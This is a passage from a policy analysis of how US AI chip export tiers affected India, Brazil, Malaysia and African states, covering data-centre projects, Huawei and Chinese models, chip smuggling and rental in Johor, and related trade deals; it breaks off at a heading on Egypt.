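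The official price of ₹65 an hour, about 70 US cents, is an average. Business Standard reports that the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 over the first three rounds, and a 40% subsidy brings that to ₹69. The lowest bid for an H100 was about ₹140, or ₹84 after the same subsidy. That is still under a dollar, while a commercial customer might pay about $3.

Even at these prices, the pool has had trouble finding users. veda.ng, citing the Economic Times, reports that the government had assigned only 12,638 of 33,099 committed chips. In August 2026 ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) put the time approved for 237 projects at 9.3 million GPU-hours:

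9,318,000 ÷ 38,231 ≈ 244 hours.

The whole pool could do that work in ten days. Developers of large models seem to have separate allocations, so this understates total use, but officials also think demand is too low. One told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government now plans to let suppliers rent their chips to customers abroad and to guarantee five years of purchases for the next 10,000 chips.

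India could still have too few clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. But it is looking for foreign customers for its American chips, so it has little reason to buy Huawei's.

### American data centres in India

The cap mattered more for American cloud companies, which have announced far larger projects than the public pool. Microsoft promised $3 billion for India on 7 January 2025, six days before the release of the tier rule, and $17.5 billion more that December. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. In December Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030, though that covers all its Indian businesses, including retail.

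The tier rule might have forced some of these companies to scale back. Under the rule's 7% limit on computing power in any one Tier 2 country, Google would have needed about 14 gigawatts worldwide before it could install one gigawatt in India (1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14), if computing power is roughly proportional to electricity use. Critics were right that the rule could have kept American companies out of a market they wanted. But Microsoft probably knew roughly what the rule would contain when it made its first promise, because Oracle had already publicly attacked the draft.

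Tariffs do not seem to have stopped these investments. American tariffs on many Indian goods reached 50% in August 2025 and were still at that level when Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their investments.

### What India bans and what it hosts

India restricted Chinese technology long before Washington assigned the country to a chip-access tier. In June 2020, after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their Himalayan border, the Indian government banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. By early 2022 it had banned about 300. Since June 2021, telecoms operators have had to buy new network equipment from sources the government trusts. India also requires Chinese companies to pass extra checks before they bid for public contracts or invest in Indian firms.

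These rules have gaps. Chinese brands sell most of India's smartphones, and none of the rules prevents an Indian company from downloading a Chinese model. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that Indian servers would host it, which he argued would address worries about data privacy. Yotta, one of the companies supplying the public chip pool, soon offered a chatbot that ran DeepSeek's model on Nvidia chips in India.

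Vaishnaw's announcement came 17 days after the tier rule, but DeepSeek's release of R1 explains the timing better, since Microsoft and Amazon added the model to their clouds the same week. India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. Indian officials were treating a model on a foreign server as a risk, whether the model was American or Chinese.

#### Sarvam starts selling Chinese models

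Sarvam, a Bangalore start-up, is India's best-known developer of domestic models. It built an early model, Sarvam-M, on a model from the French company Mistral. It then trained a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch on subsidised chips from the IndiaAI Mission, and it is working on one with a trillion parameters.

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, which lets customers use several open models on servers in India. The models include Sarvam's own and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar has said that India uses "a few trillion" tokens a day and imports most of them. If he means three trillion, and if most of Sarvam's customers are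 Indian, V4.1 Flash on Sarvam's platform handles about 15% of India's token use.

The launch angered people online, partly because another co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, warned in the same week that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). In defence, Raghavan said that data leaves the country only when someone else's server runs the model. Kumar said that selling tokens would help pay for Sarvam's own models, which are expensive to build.

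S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, defended Sarvam, finding no misuse of public support because the company had bought the chips for Token Factory with private money. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) also quotes him saying that government departments use open-weight models because they keep data in India. He did not say whether any of them were Chinese.

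This is a substantial move toward Chinese AI in a country that is unusually wary of China. Chip restrictions explain it poorly. India had faced no cap for 18 months, its public chips were underused, and Sarvam needed plenty of hardware to run the Chinese models. Washington's June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to two Anthropic models may have made local hosting more attractive, but Sarvam's founders gave revenue and data as their reasons.

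American companies with no access problem have also chosen Chinese models. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes an inquiry by two congressional committees. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and DoorDash reported using 25 families of Chinese models. The coding company Cursor built its main model on Moonshot's Kimi but may now phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. India's tier is therefore not needed to explain why an Indian firm would choose DeepSeek.

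### Pax Silica and an unsigned trade agreement

India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, on 20 February 2026, the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) calls the invitation an about-turn from the tier rule, because the group promises trusted partners access to the full American AI stack. He notes that the group had not attached licence requirements to that promise.

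The promise changed little for Indian companies, which had been free to order American chips since May 2025. India mostly gained recognition as a trusted partner, which matters if the problem was offence at the ranking. Bhandari still expects India to avoid depending too heavily on American technology. He thinks that if India ever bars Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei, and not because Washington asks.

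Bhandari also thinks Indian firms might choose cheap Chinese AI hardware over locally made equipment. But American export controls have left China short of chips and chipmaking machines, so Chinese firms are giving up sales in India to meet demand at home. If he is right, those controls have done more to keep Chinese chips out of India than any offer to India has.

Two weeks before India joined Pax Silica, India and the United States published the framework of an interim trade deal. According to the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), they will "significantly increase" trade in technology products, including GPUs and other data centre equipment. India also agreed to end import licensing that delays or limits sales of American information technology, and both sides promised to cooperate on export controls. American tariffs on many Indian goods were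 to fall to 18%.

The statement gives no number of chips and doesn't guarantee that Washington will keep sales free of licences. India intends to spend $500 billion over five years on purchases that include technology, energy, aircraft, precious metals and coking coal. The statement doesn't divide this total among products, but for illustration, if even 2% went to H100s at about $25,000 each, India could buy 400,000 chips, eight times the old cap.

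The India-US trade deal remained unsigned in late November, as IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) noted after the White House counted it as an achievement. India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the talks were nearly finished but signing had to wait for a new American tariff system, according to webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026). Tariffs have caused the delay, and chips have been one of the easier subjects.

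### Brazil's AI plan and the cost of servers

Brazil had smaller ambitions for its own computing power. In July 2024, President Lula's government presented a national AI plan worth R$23 billion (about $4 billion) over four years. It included funding to upgrade Santos Dumont, a research supercomputer near Rio de Janeiro, and to acquire a machine that would rank among the world's five most powerful. The plan set aside about R$1.8 billion (roughly $320 million) for the new machine. Spent entirely on H100s at $25,000 each, that would buy about 13,000 chips, a quarter of Brazil's cap.

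The Santos Dumont upgrade used chips from Nvidia and AMD. Brazil's largest commercial investments also came from American companies. In September 2024, Microsoft promised R$14.7 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Amazon promised R$10.1 billion over ten years. Brazil was therefore already relying on American firms for its public research computing and much of its commercial cloud four months before the tier rule.

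Taxes probably limited Brazilian compute more than the cap would have. By the finance ministry's estimate, data centres abroad process about 60% of the country's digital workload, partly because Brazil taxes imported servers heavily. Suppose that taxes add 30% to the price. A fixed budget then buys

1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 77%

as many chips. That loss affects every buyer from the first chip, while the cap would have affected nobody until the country had imported 50,000 H100s in large orders.

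In September 2025 Lula's government suspended several federal taxes on data centre equipment through a temporary measure called Redata. To qualify, companies had to use clean electricity, reserve a share of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invest in local research. The measure applied equally to Microsoft and Chinese firms. It lapsed in February 2026 with a replacement bill still before the Senate, leaving investors unsure what their equipment would cost.

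### TikTok's data centre in Ceará

The largest Chinese AI-related project in Brazil is a data centre for ByteDance's TikTok. In December 2025 TikTok said it would invest more than R$200 billion (about $38 billion) in the site, near the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Its partners are the data centre developer Omnia and the wind power company Casa dos Ventos. They expect to start operating it in 2027 with about 200 megawatts.

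A supply of 200 megawatts could run roughly 143,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, nearly three times Brazil's old cap. TikTok will surely use some of that power for storage and ordinary servers, so the number of AI chips may be much lower.

Ceará has strong winds, and undersea cables connect nearby Fortaleza with North America, Europe and Africa. The site is also in an export zone, which gives tax relief to companies that sell services abroad. ByteDance was already considering the site in the spring of 2025, before the United States raised tariffs on Brazil.

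Brazil's place in Tier 2 gave ByteDance no reason to choose Ceará, because Chinese companies like ByteDance had needed a licence for advanced chips everywhere since 2023. ByteDance is mainly buying land, electricity and connections to serve its own users, so the project gives Brazilian companies little new choice of AI supplier.

The American rule of November 2026 could lead ByteDance to install Chinese chips in the Ceará data centre if it wants to train large models there and can't get a licence. Brazil would then have many Chinese AI chips even though no Brazilian customer had chosen them.

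### Huawei's cloud and agreements with Beijing

Huawei sells directly to Brazilian customers, including the state. Serpro, the federal government's own IT company, also resells Huawei's cloud services to public agencies, alongside those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The government's secure phone network, by contrast, in effect excluded Huawei. An agency that uses Serpro can place one system with Huawei and another with Microsoft without holding a separate tender for each.

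Brazil's formal cooperation with China on AI also began before the tier rule. When Xi Jinping visited Brasília in November 2024, the two governments signed 37 agreements, including one on a joint laboratory for machinery and AI on small farms. Telebras, a state telecoms company, agreed to work with SpaceSail, a Chinese competitor to the satellite internet service Starlink. Even so, Brazil declined to join the Belt and Road Initiative.

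Lula signed more agreements in Beijing on 13 May 2025, the day Washington announced it was withdrawing the tier rule. Officials plan state visits months ahead, and this one continued a well-established policy. The farm laboratory is also a research project, not a large order for Chinese hardware.

Brazil therefore had a Chinese cloud, a state reseller for it and political agreements with Beijing by the end of 2024. But it still had no known installation of Huawei's AI chips in late 2026. Huawei was only considering them for Latin America in June 2026.

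### Tariffs, judges and social media

Brazil's relations with Washington became much worse in 2025 for reasons unrelated to chips. In July, President Trump wrote to Lula threatening a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and complaining about the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social media companies. The tariff took effect in August, with exemptions for hundreds of products. Washington also began a trade investigation that covered digital services and Pix, Brazil's public payment system.

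The dispute over social media began before the tier rule. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, Musk's social network, for more than a month after the company defied court orders. In June 2025, the court increased platforms' liability for what their users post, a change American companies opposed.

American tariffs on Brazilian coffee do not raise the price of Nvidia chips in Brazil, so they could encourage Brazil to buy Chinese technology only indirectly, by making politicians resentful or giving them a reason to retaliate.

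American sanctions gave Brazilian officials a more practical reason for concern. On 30 July 2025 Washington sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge in charge of Bolsonaro's case, barring American companies from doing business with him. It lifted the sanctions in December. Until then, a court or ministry that stored its records with an American cloud company had to consider what might happen if Washington sanctioned the institution itself. A Brazilian agency that moved to Huawei's cloud in late 2025 might have done so for that reason, even with unlimited access to American chips.

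India had its own quarrel with Washington, which had imposed a 50% tariff on Indian goods, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. Modi visited China at the end of August 2025, for the first time in seven years, and direct flights between the two countries resumed that autumn. But India did not invite Huawei back into its 5G networks, and it joined Pax Silica six months after Modi's visit. If tariffs pushed India toward China, they affected its diplomacy much more than its choice of AI hardware.

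The order of events helps separate these causes. The tier rule could have influenced decisions most strongly from January to May 2025, before the tariff disputes peaked. In those months India expanded a pool of American chips and arranged to host DeepSeek, while Brazil kept its suppliers. Sarvam's new service and TikTok's investment came later, when neither country faced a cap.

### Before and after January 2025

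The main differences between the two countries existed before the rule. India restricted Chinese apps and network equipment in 2020 and 2021 because of a border conflict. Brazil never had such a conflict with China, and its operators already used a great deal of Huawei equipment. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute Brazil's larger Chinese presence in 2026 to American chip policy.

The biggest changes in India after January 2025 were that Chinese models became good enough to attract Indian companies and that American cloud companies greatly expanded their plans there. In Brazil, the new development was TikTok's project. Both countries were in the same tier throughout, so the tier can't explain why they changed in different ways. It could in principle have pushed both slightly toward China, and comparing the two countries would not reveal that. But the chip purchases show no sign of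 such a push, and American firms adopted Chinese models too, which suggests that India's shift would have happened regardless of its tier.

Since 19 November 2026, Brazilian companies have needed a licence to import advanced American chips, while Indian companies have not. The research laboratory that runs Santos Dumont, for example, needs permission for its next Nvidia chips. Eleven days after the rule took effect, Huawei began offering its Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers through its cloud. If Brazilian institutions start renting them in 2027 and cite licence delays as the reason, while Indian institutions keep buying Nvidia chips, that would be stronger evidence for the exclusion argument than anything either country did in 2025.

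## Malaysia between American chips and Huawei

The tier rule gave Malaysia the same cap as India and Brazil, but Malaysia would have reached it much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in the state of Johor now has almost twelve times the computing power that the cap would have allowed the whole country to import in three years. The best-known announcement of a national AI system running on Huawei's chips also came from Malaysia, but the minister's office retracted it a day later.

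### Data centres in Johor

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres for several years because they used so much electricity, and developers built instead in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Johor had almost no capacity in 2020 but about 80% of Malaysia's total by 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by the regional economic research body AMRO. In the first half of 2026 Johor had 1,110 megawatts in operation and nearly three times as much under construction or planned (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*).

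The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave a much larger figure for the whole country in November: 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Most of that is probably not in use. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former project manager says that operators may reserve a lot of electricity early to lock in the price, even if they later pay a penalty for not using it.

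The campus that Epoch studied belongs to DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the foreign arm of the Chinese operator GDS. Epoch estimates that the campus had the equivalent of 34,000 H100s at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 most recently. Epoch bases these figures partly on construction progress and power supply, so the true number is lower if many of the machines are ordinary servers. Even a quarter of the estimated growth since 2024 would have been more than twice Malaysia's cap of 50,000.

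Customs statistics are a poor guide to the value of Malaysia's AI chip imports because servers arrive under broad computer categories and the country's chip-packaging factories import many other semiconductors. Epoch's cost estimate of $17.9 billion for this one campus gives a better idea of the scale, whereas buying the full country cap in H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion.

American cloud companies with validated status could have kept building in Johor despite the cap, up to their own limits. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, names Microsoft among the state's investors, along with Nvidia and TikTok. Other operators depend heavily on Chinese customers. Industry insiders estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that half could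 power

700,000 ÷ 1.4 = 500,000 H100s,

or ten times the cap, although some of it runs online shops and social media. An operator with many Chinese tenants would probably have had trouble passing the security checks for validated status.

The cap would almost certainly have stopped some chip purchases in Malaysia. But much of the unmet demand would have come from Chinese companies, and Malaysian banks and hospitals could still have rented computing power from Microsoft.

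### Malaysia's response to the tier rule

Shares in Malaysian data centre companies fell when Washington published the rule. The trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, tried to reassure the Americans. In March 2025, while the rule was still pending, he told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that his government would regulate data centres more tightly.

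The rule's defenders expected this kind of behaviour from a country that needs American chips. But the concession was small, since watching shipments more closely did not require any Malaysian company to drop a Chinese customer or remove Huawei equipment, as G42 had done in the Emirates.

### The Huawei announcement of May 2025

The Malaysian announcement came six days after Washington withdrew the tier rule and warned about the use of Huawei's Ascend chips:

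- On Monday 19 May Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Her prepared remarks promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). She said that a local company, Skyvast, was already running a DeepSeek model on eight Ascend chips, as Developing Telecoms reports.
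- On Tuesday 20 May David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared reports of the speech and cited it as a reason for having withdrawn the tier rule, according to Fortune (2025). Teo's office then said that it had retracted her remarks about Huawei, and gave no explanation.
- By Wednesday 21 May the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) had called the project a private initiative that was not part of any agreement between governments, as Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reports.
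- Huawei denied having sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, gave the same account of sales on Thursday 22 May.

A standard AI server holds eight chips, so the system Teo launched was probably a single machine. Huawei's denial and Teo's speech could both be accurate if Huawei lent the server or Skyvast got it from someone else. There is no public evidence that the other chips arrived. When Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Malaysia was considering Huawei again, it said a purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, so the 2025 plan had evidently not led to such a purchase.

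Sacks treated the speech as proof that American restrictions were helping Huawei. The timing partly supports him, since Skyvast and Huawei must have planned the project while the tier rule was still pending. But the cap did not force Skyvast to choose Huawei, because the small-order exception would have let it import 3,400 of the more powerful H100s by the end of 2026. Skyvast may simply have found a Chinese supplier willing to offer chips and a model together.

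The retraction better supports the defenders of tiered access, because Malaysia backed away within a day of attracting attention in Washington. Malaysia may have feared losing Nvidia chips, being penalized for using Ascend chips, or harming its ongoing tariff negotiations with the United States. Only the first fear would show that chip access gave Washington leverage.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

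One way Chinese companies can benefit from Nvidia chips in Malaysia is smuggling, in which a company imports servers there and secretly sends them on to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which suppliers had sold to Singapore companies and which then went to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

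The other way is to rent the chips without moving them. A company from a third country buys the servers and installs them in Johor. Engineers in China upload their data and programs, train a model on the servers and download the result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. The Chinese company has used American chips without importing any, which was generally legal until November 2026.

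Some companies don't even trust the network with their data. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre to train its models. If each held eight H100s, they had a total processing performance of

300 × 8 × 15,800 ≈ 38 million TPP,

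or three times the level at which the new American rule requires a licence. Larger customers rent far more. In March 2026 the same newspaper reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At 36,000 TPP each, that one arrangement comes to 1.3 billion TPP, well over the old country cap.

Malaysian law does little to reveal these arrangements. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are. According to Teoh, Nvidia itself limits its cloud partners to doing no more than 49% of their business with Chinese customers. Tanner notes in *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access* that YTL, one of those partners, denied a report in November 2026 that its data centre unit had helped Chinese customers access Nvidia chips.

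Chinese demand complicates the claim that exclusion drives Malaysia toward China. Malaysia already did a lot of business with Chinese technology companies before Washington restricted its access to American chips, and that business was the main reason for the restrictions. Someone who finds that Malaysia has both more Chinese companies and more American restrictions than India could easily conclude, wrongly, that the restrictions brought the companies there.

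### The threat of July 2025 and Malaysia's permit rule

In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Washington did not issue it that year. On 14 July, about a week after the first reports, Malaysia announced its own control on American chips leaving the country (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

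This is one of the clearest cases of American leverage in Malaysia, because the timing suggests that a mere draft produced a new regulation. But the regulation was weaker than it first sounded. In *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments*, the state news agency Bernama described a permit requirement for all exports and transits of high-performance American AI chips. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners read the duty more narrowly, writing in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* that exporters must give 30 days' notice if they know or believe that the chips may be used for a restricted activity.

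MITI issued the directive under a "catch-all" section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this section lets the ministry regulate unlisted goods that someone knows or reasonably believes may help to spread weapons of mass destruction. A shipment to a Chinese chatbot company does not obviously meet that test, and smugglers are unlikely to report their suspicions.

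The directive also did not restrict the chip rental business that fills Malaysia's data centres. It targeted the re-export of chips, which embarrasses the government and earns the country very little. A hedging state would do the same, so the permit rule fits the hedging explanation as well as the leverage one.

### The trade agreement with the United States

On 26 October 2025, Malaysia went further on paper when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. Under Article 5.2, as reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Malaysia is to cooperate with the United States on controlling sensitive technology, align with American export controls and ensure that its companies do not backfill or undermine them.

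Backfill here means selling China what the United States withholds, so the promise would apply most directly to Malaysian companies that supply Chinese ones. Washington would find it harder to invoke the promise against a purchase from Huawei, unless it argued that buying Ascend chips undermined its controls on Huawei.

Critics in Malaysia said the agreement gave away the country's neutrality. MITI disagreed, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) begins with questions about whether Malaysia would have to follow American sanctions and whether Article 5.2 could undermine its sovereignty. Five opposition members of parliament sued over the agreement. In June 2026 Anwar and the government applied to have the suit struck out, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026).

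The agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures, and in mid-July 2026 Malaysia had not decided whether to ratify it. The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports that Johari promised a proper assessment and consultation with members of parliament first. Article 5.2 does not bind Malaysia unless it has ratified the agreement since then.

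Malaysia has also had less reason to ratify the agreement quickly since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to soften. Malaysia's trade with the United States grew by 10.1% in the first four months of the year, although the agreement had not been ratified, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

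Tiered access deserves little credit for Malaysia's promise in Article 5.2. Malaysia made it while negotiating over tariffs, when its companies could already buy Nvidia chips without a licence.

### Malaysian models and their bases

Malaysian developers have used both American and Chinese technology. Mesolitica, a Kuala Lumpur start-up, has published Malay-language versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In August 2025 YTL launched ILMU, which it describes as a homegrown model. YTL's AI cloud in Johor uses Nvidia chips. Also in August, another Malaysian company, Zetrix AI, launched NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users that draws on DeepSeek's technology.

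Like AI Singapore's use of several base models, these choices support the view that developers pick whichever open model suits the job.

### A national AI cloud on Ascend chips

Malaysia's most serious interest in Huawei came in 2026. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government project to build AI infrastructure that keeps national data under Malaysian control, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. In September, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, notes that the number of chips was unclear and that the government had not announced a decision.

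Huawei could probably supply the project if it wanted the prestige, though Chinese customers would have to wait a little longer for their chips. If half of the budget went on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch assumes for Huawei's newer 950DT, Malaysia would get about 12,000 chips. That is equal to 3% of the 910Cs that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

Telekom Malaysia could keep data in Malaysia just as safely on Nvidia chips that it owned, so the wish to keep data in the country does not by itself explain a preference for Huawei. Price might explain it. A person familiar with the government's discussions said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story. Fear of being cut off from American chips in future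 might also explain it. Malaysian companies needed no American licence in September 2026, but officials had known for over a year that Washington was considering requiring one.

This is the best Malaysian evidence for Brad Smith's version of the exclusion argument, which rests on doubt about future supply. But it is equally consistent with hedging, because a government that wanted two suppliers on principle would also have considered Huawei for a state project while private operators installed large numbers of Nvidia chips in Johor.

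The American licence requirement of November 2026 will make Telekom Malaysia's eventual choice of chips harder to interpret. The company now needs permission to buy advanced Nvidia chips, so critics will blame the rule if the company chooses Huawei. But Malaysia was already leaning toward Huawei two months before the rule appeared.

### After the November rule

The new rule hurt the data centre industry at once, and some of the damage came earlier, while investors were waiting for it. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the diversion scandal. A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that projects in South-East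 Asia might shrink, with up to half of the future capacity signed for never being built. He did not predict a wave of orders for Huawei.

The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. On 12 November, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After the rule came out, he told operators to comply. When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, MITI had operators told not to host or serve them.

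On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules properly because it did not know who was importing the chips, and that it had asked Washington for a list of importers. The same day, Anwar said Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has money at stake on both sides. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved about 60 billion ringgit of American investment and 38 billion of Chinese.

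## African states, scarce compute and Huawei networks

A single campus in Johor could have used up Malaysia's cap several times over. The 46 African states in the tier rule's middle tier could together have imported

46 × 50,000 = 2.3 million H100s

by the end of 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would draw 3.2 gigawatts, about nine times the active capacity of every data centre in Africa. Most African buyers run out of money, electricity or customers long before they could reach an American limit.

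### Data centres and developers

Africa has 360 megawatts of active data centre capacity, another 238 under construction and 656 planned, according to an industry report summarised in *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The report puts Africa's share of world capacity at 0.6%, but its world total of 5.5 gigawatts would make that share 6.5%. The lower figure is more plausible, since other estimates are also below 1%. For AI alone, The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* cites an analyst's estimate of roughly 0.2%.

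Outside South Africa, only about a third of built data centre capacity is live or fully fitted out, according to TechAfrica News (2026).

The most quoted figure on developers is that 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still relied on it in November. The figure comes from Tsado and Lee's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (2024), which used data on 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs at their workplace. Another 4% could pay for cloud GPUs, mostly spending no more than about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. The figure is two years old and describes people who joined one network, not African companies or ministries. Tsado also co-founded a group that promotes African AI computing, so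 he had a reason to stress the shortage. But the finding that most of these developers had no paid access doesn't depend much on the exact percentage.

Tsado and Miller (2025), in *Africa’s AI moment*, estimate that African researchers and smaller companies will lack 7 million GPU-hours for training models over three years. That sounds like a lot, but

7,000,000 ÷ (3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 266 chips

running continuously could supply it. The small-order exception would have let one university import six times as many H100s in a single year. The estimate may be too low, because people who can't afford compute don't plan projects that need it. Tsado and Miller also report that many data centre operators have under-used racks, and they blame the high price of GPUs and uncertain demand.

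Price is a bigger obstacle in Africa than in richer regions. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of GDP per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. These figures must refer to cheaper GPUs, since an H100 at $25,000 costs more than ten times Kenya's GDP per head.

### Cassava's chips and the cap

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is the best-known African buyer. In March 2025, while the tier rule was still pending, it announced a plan to install Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. According to TechCentral, it might spend up to $720 million, starting with 3,000 chips in South Africa by June.

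Delivery has been slower, and the company's statements don't quite agree. In November 2025, Masiyiwa said that Cassava had recently acquired 12,000 GPUs (Mzekandaba, 2025, *Cassava’s Cape-based AI factory makes headway*). The following May, the head of its South African business told ITWeb that 12,000 to 13,000 chips across the continent was still an "aspiration", and that the Cape Town site would go live soon.

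TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, gives a better idea of what Cassava had installed. Its June 2026 list ranks the Cape Town machine 36th in the world, with Nvidia H200 chips and 285,696 processor cores. TOP500 counts cores in both the ordinary processors and the GPUs. If each server has two 48-core processors and eight H200s with 132 cores each, it has 96 + 1,056 = 1,152 cores, and

285,696 ÷ 1,152 = 248 servers, or 1,984 H200s.

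That is about two thirds of the chips Cassava had promised South Africa for the previous summer, and it comes to 31 million TPP, slightly more than the small-order exception allowed one buyer in a calendar year. Cassava could have stayed within the exception by taking some chips in December and the rest in January.

The table compares the largest known plans with one country's cap. It assumes H200s unless it says otherwise.

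| Project | Chips | Share of one country's cap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratos Lab, South Africa | more than 400 | about 1% | Installation began in August |
| Cassava, Cape Town | 1,984 | 4% | Running |
| Cassava's plan for five countries | 12,000 | 24% | Cape Town and Egypt open |
| Cassava's new fundraising | about 17,000 GB300s | 127% | Talks with investors |
| 500-megawatt site near Casablanca | equal to 357,000 H100s | 714% | Planned |

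Tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* reports that Stratos Lab and its partners, one of them from Dubai, describe their system as Africa's most powerful AI cloud. Cassava's system has nearly five times as many chips.

The fundraising figure is an estimate. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Cassava is talking to American and Middle Eastern investors. If the $720 million in Cassava's original plan covered all 12,000 chips, each would cost about $60,000, and $1 billion would buy about 17,000 at that price. Even if all 17,000 were GB300s, Cassava would exceed the old cap only by putting at least about four fifths of them in one country, and it intends to spread them across several.

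Popa also reports that Cassava's Cape Town site is already running at full capacity. Its 1,984 chips can supply 17 million GPU-hours a year, far more than the three-year shortage Tsado and Miller estimated. Either their estimate is much too low or Cassava mainly serves organisations larger than the start-ups and researchers they had in mind.

Morocco is the clearest case in which the cap could have mattered. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the Casablanca site. If the site really used 500 megawatts for AI chips, it would exceed the old rule's cap seven times over unless it had a validated operator. But the plan is to buy American chips, which Morocco can now do without a licence.

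#### Egypt has needed licences since 2023

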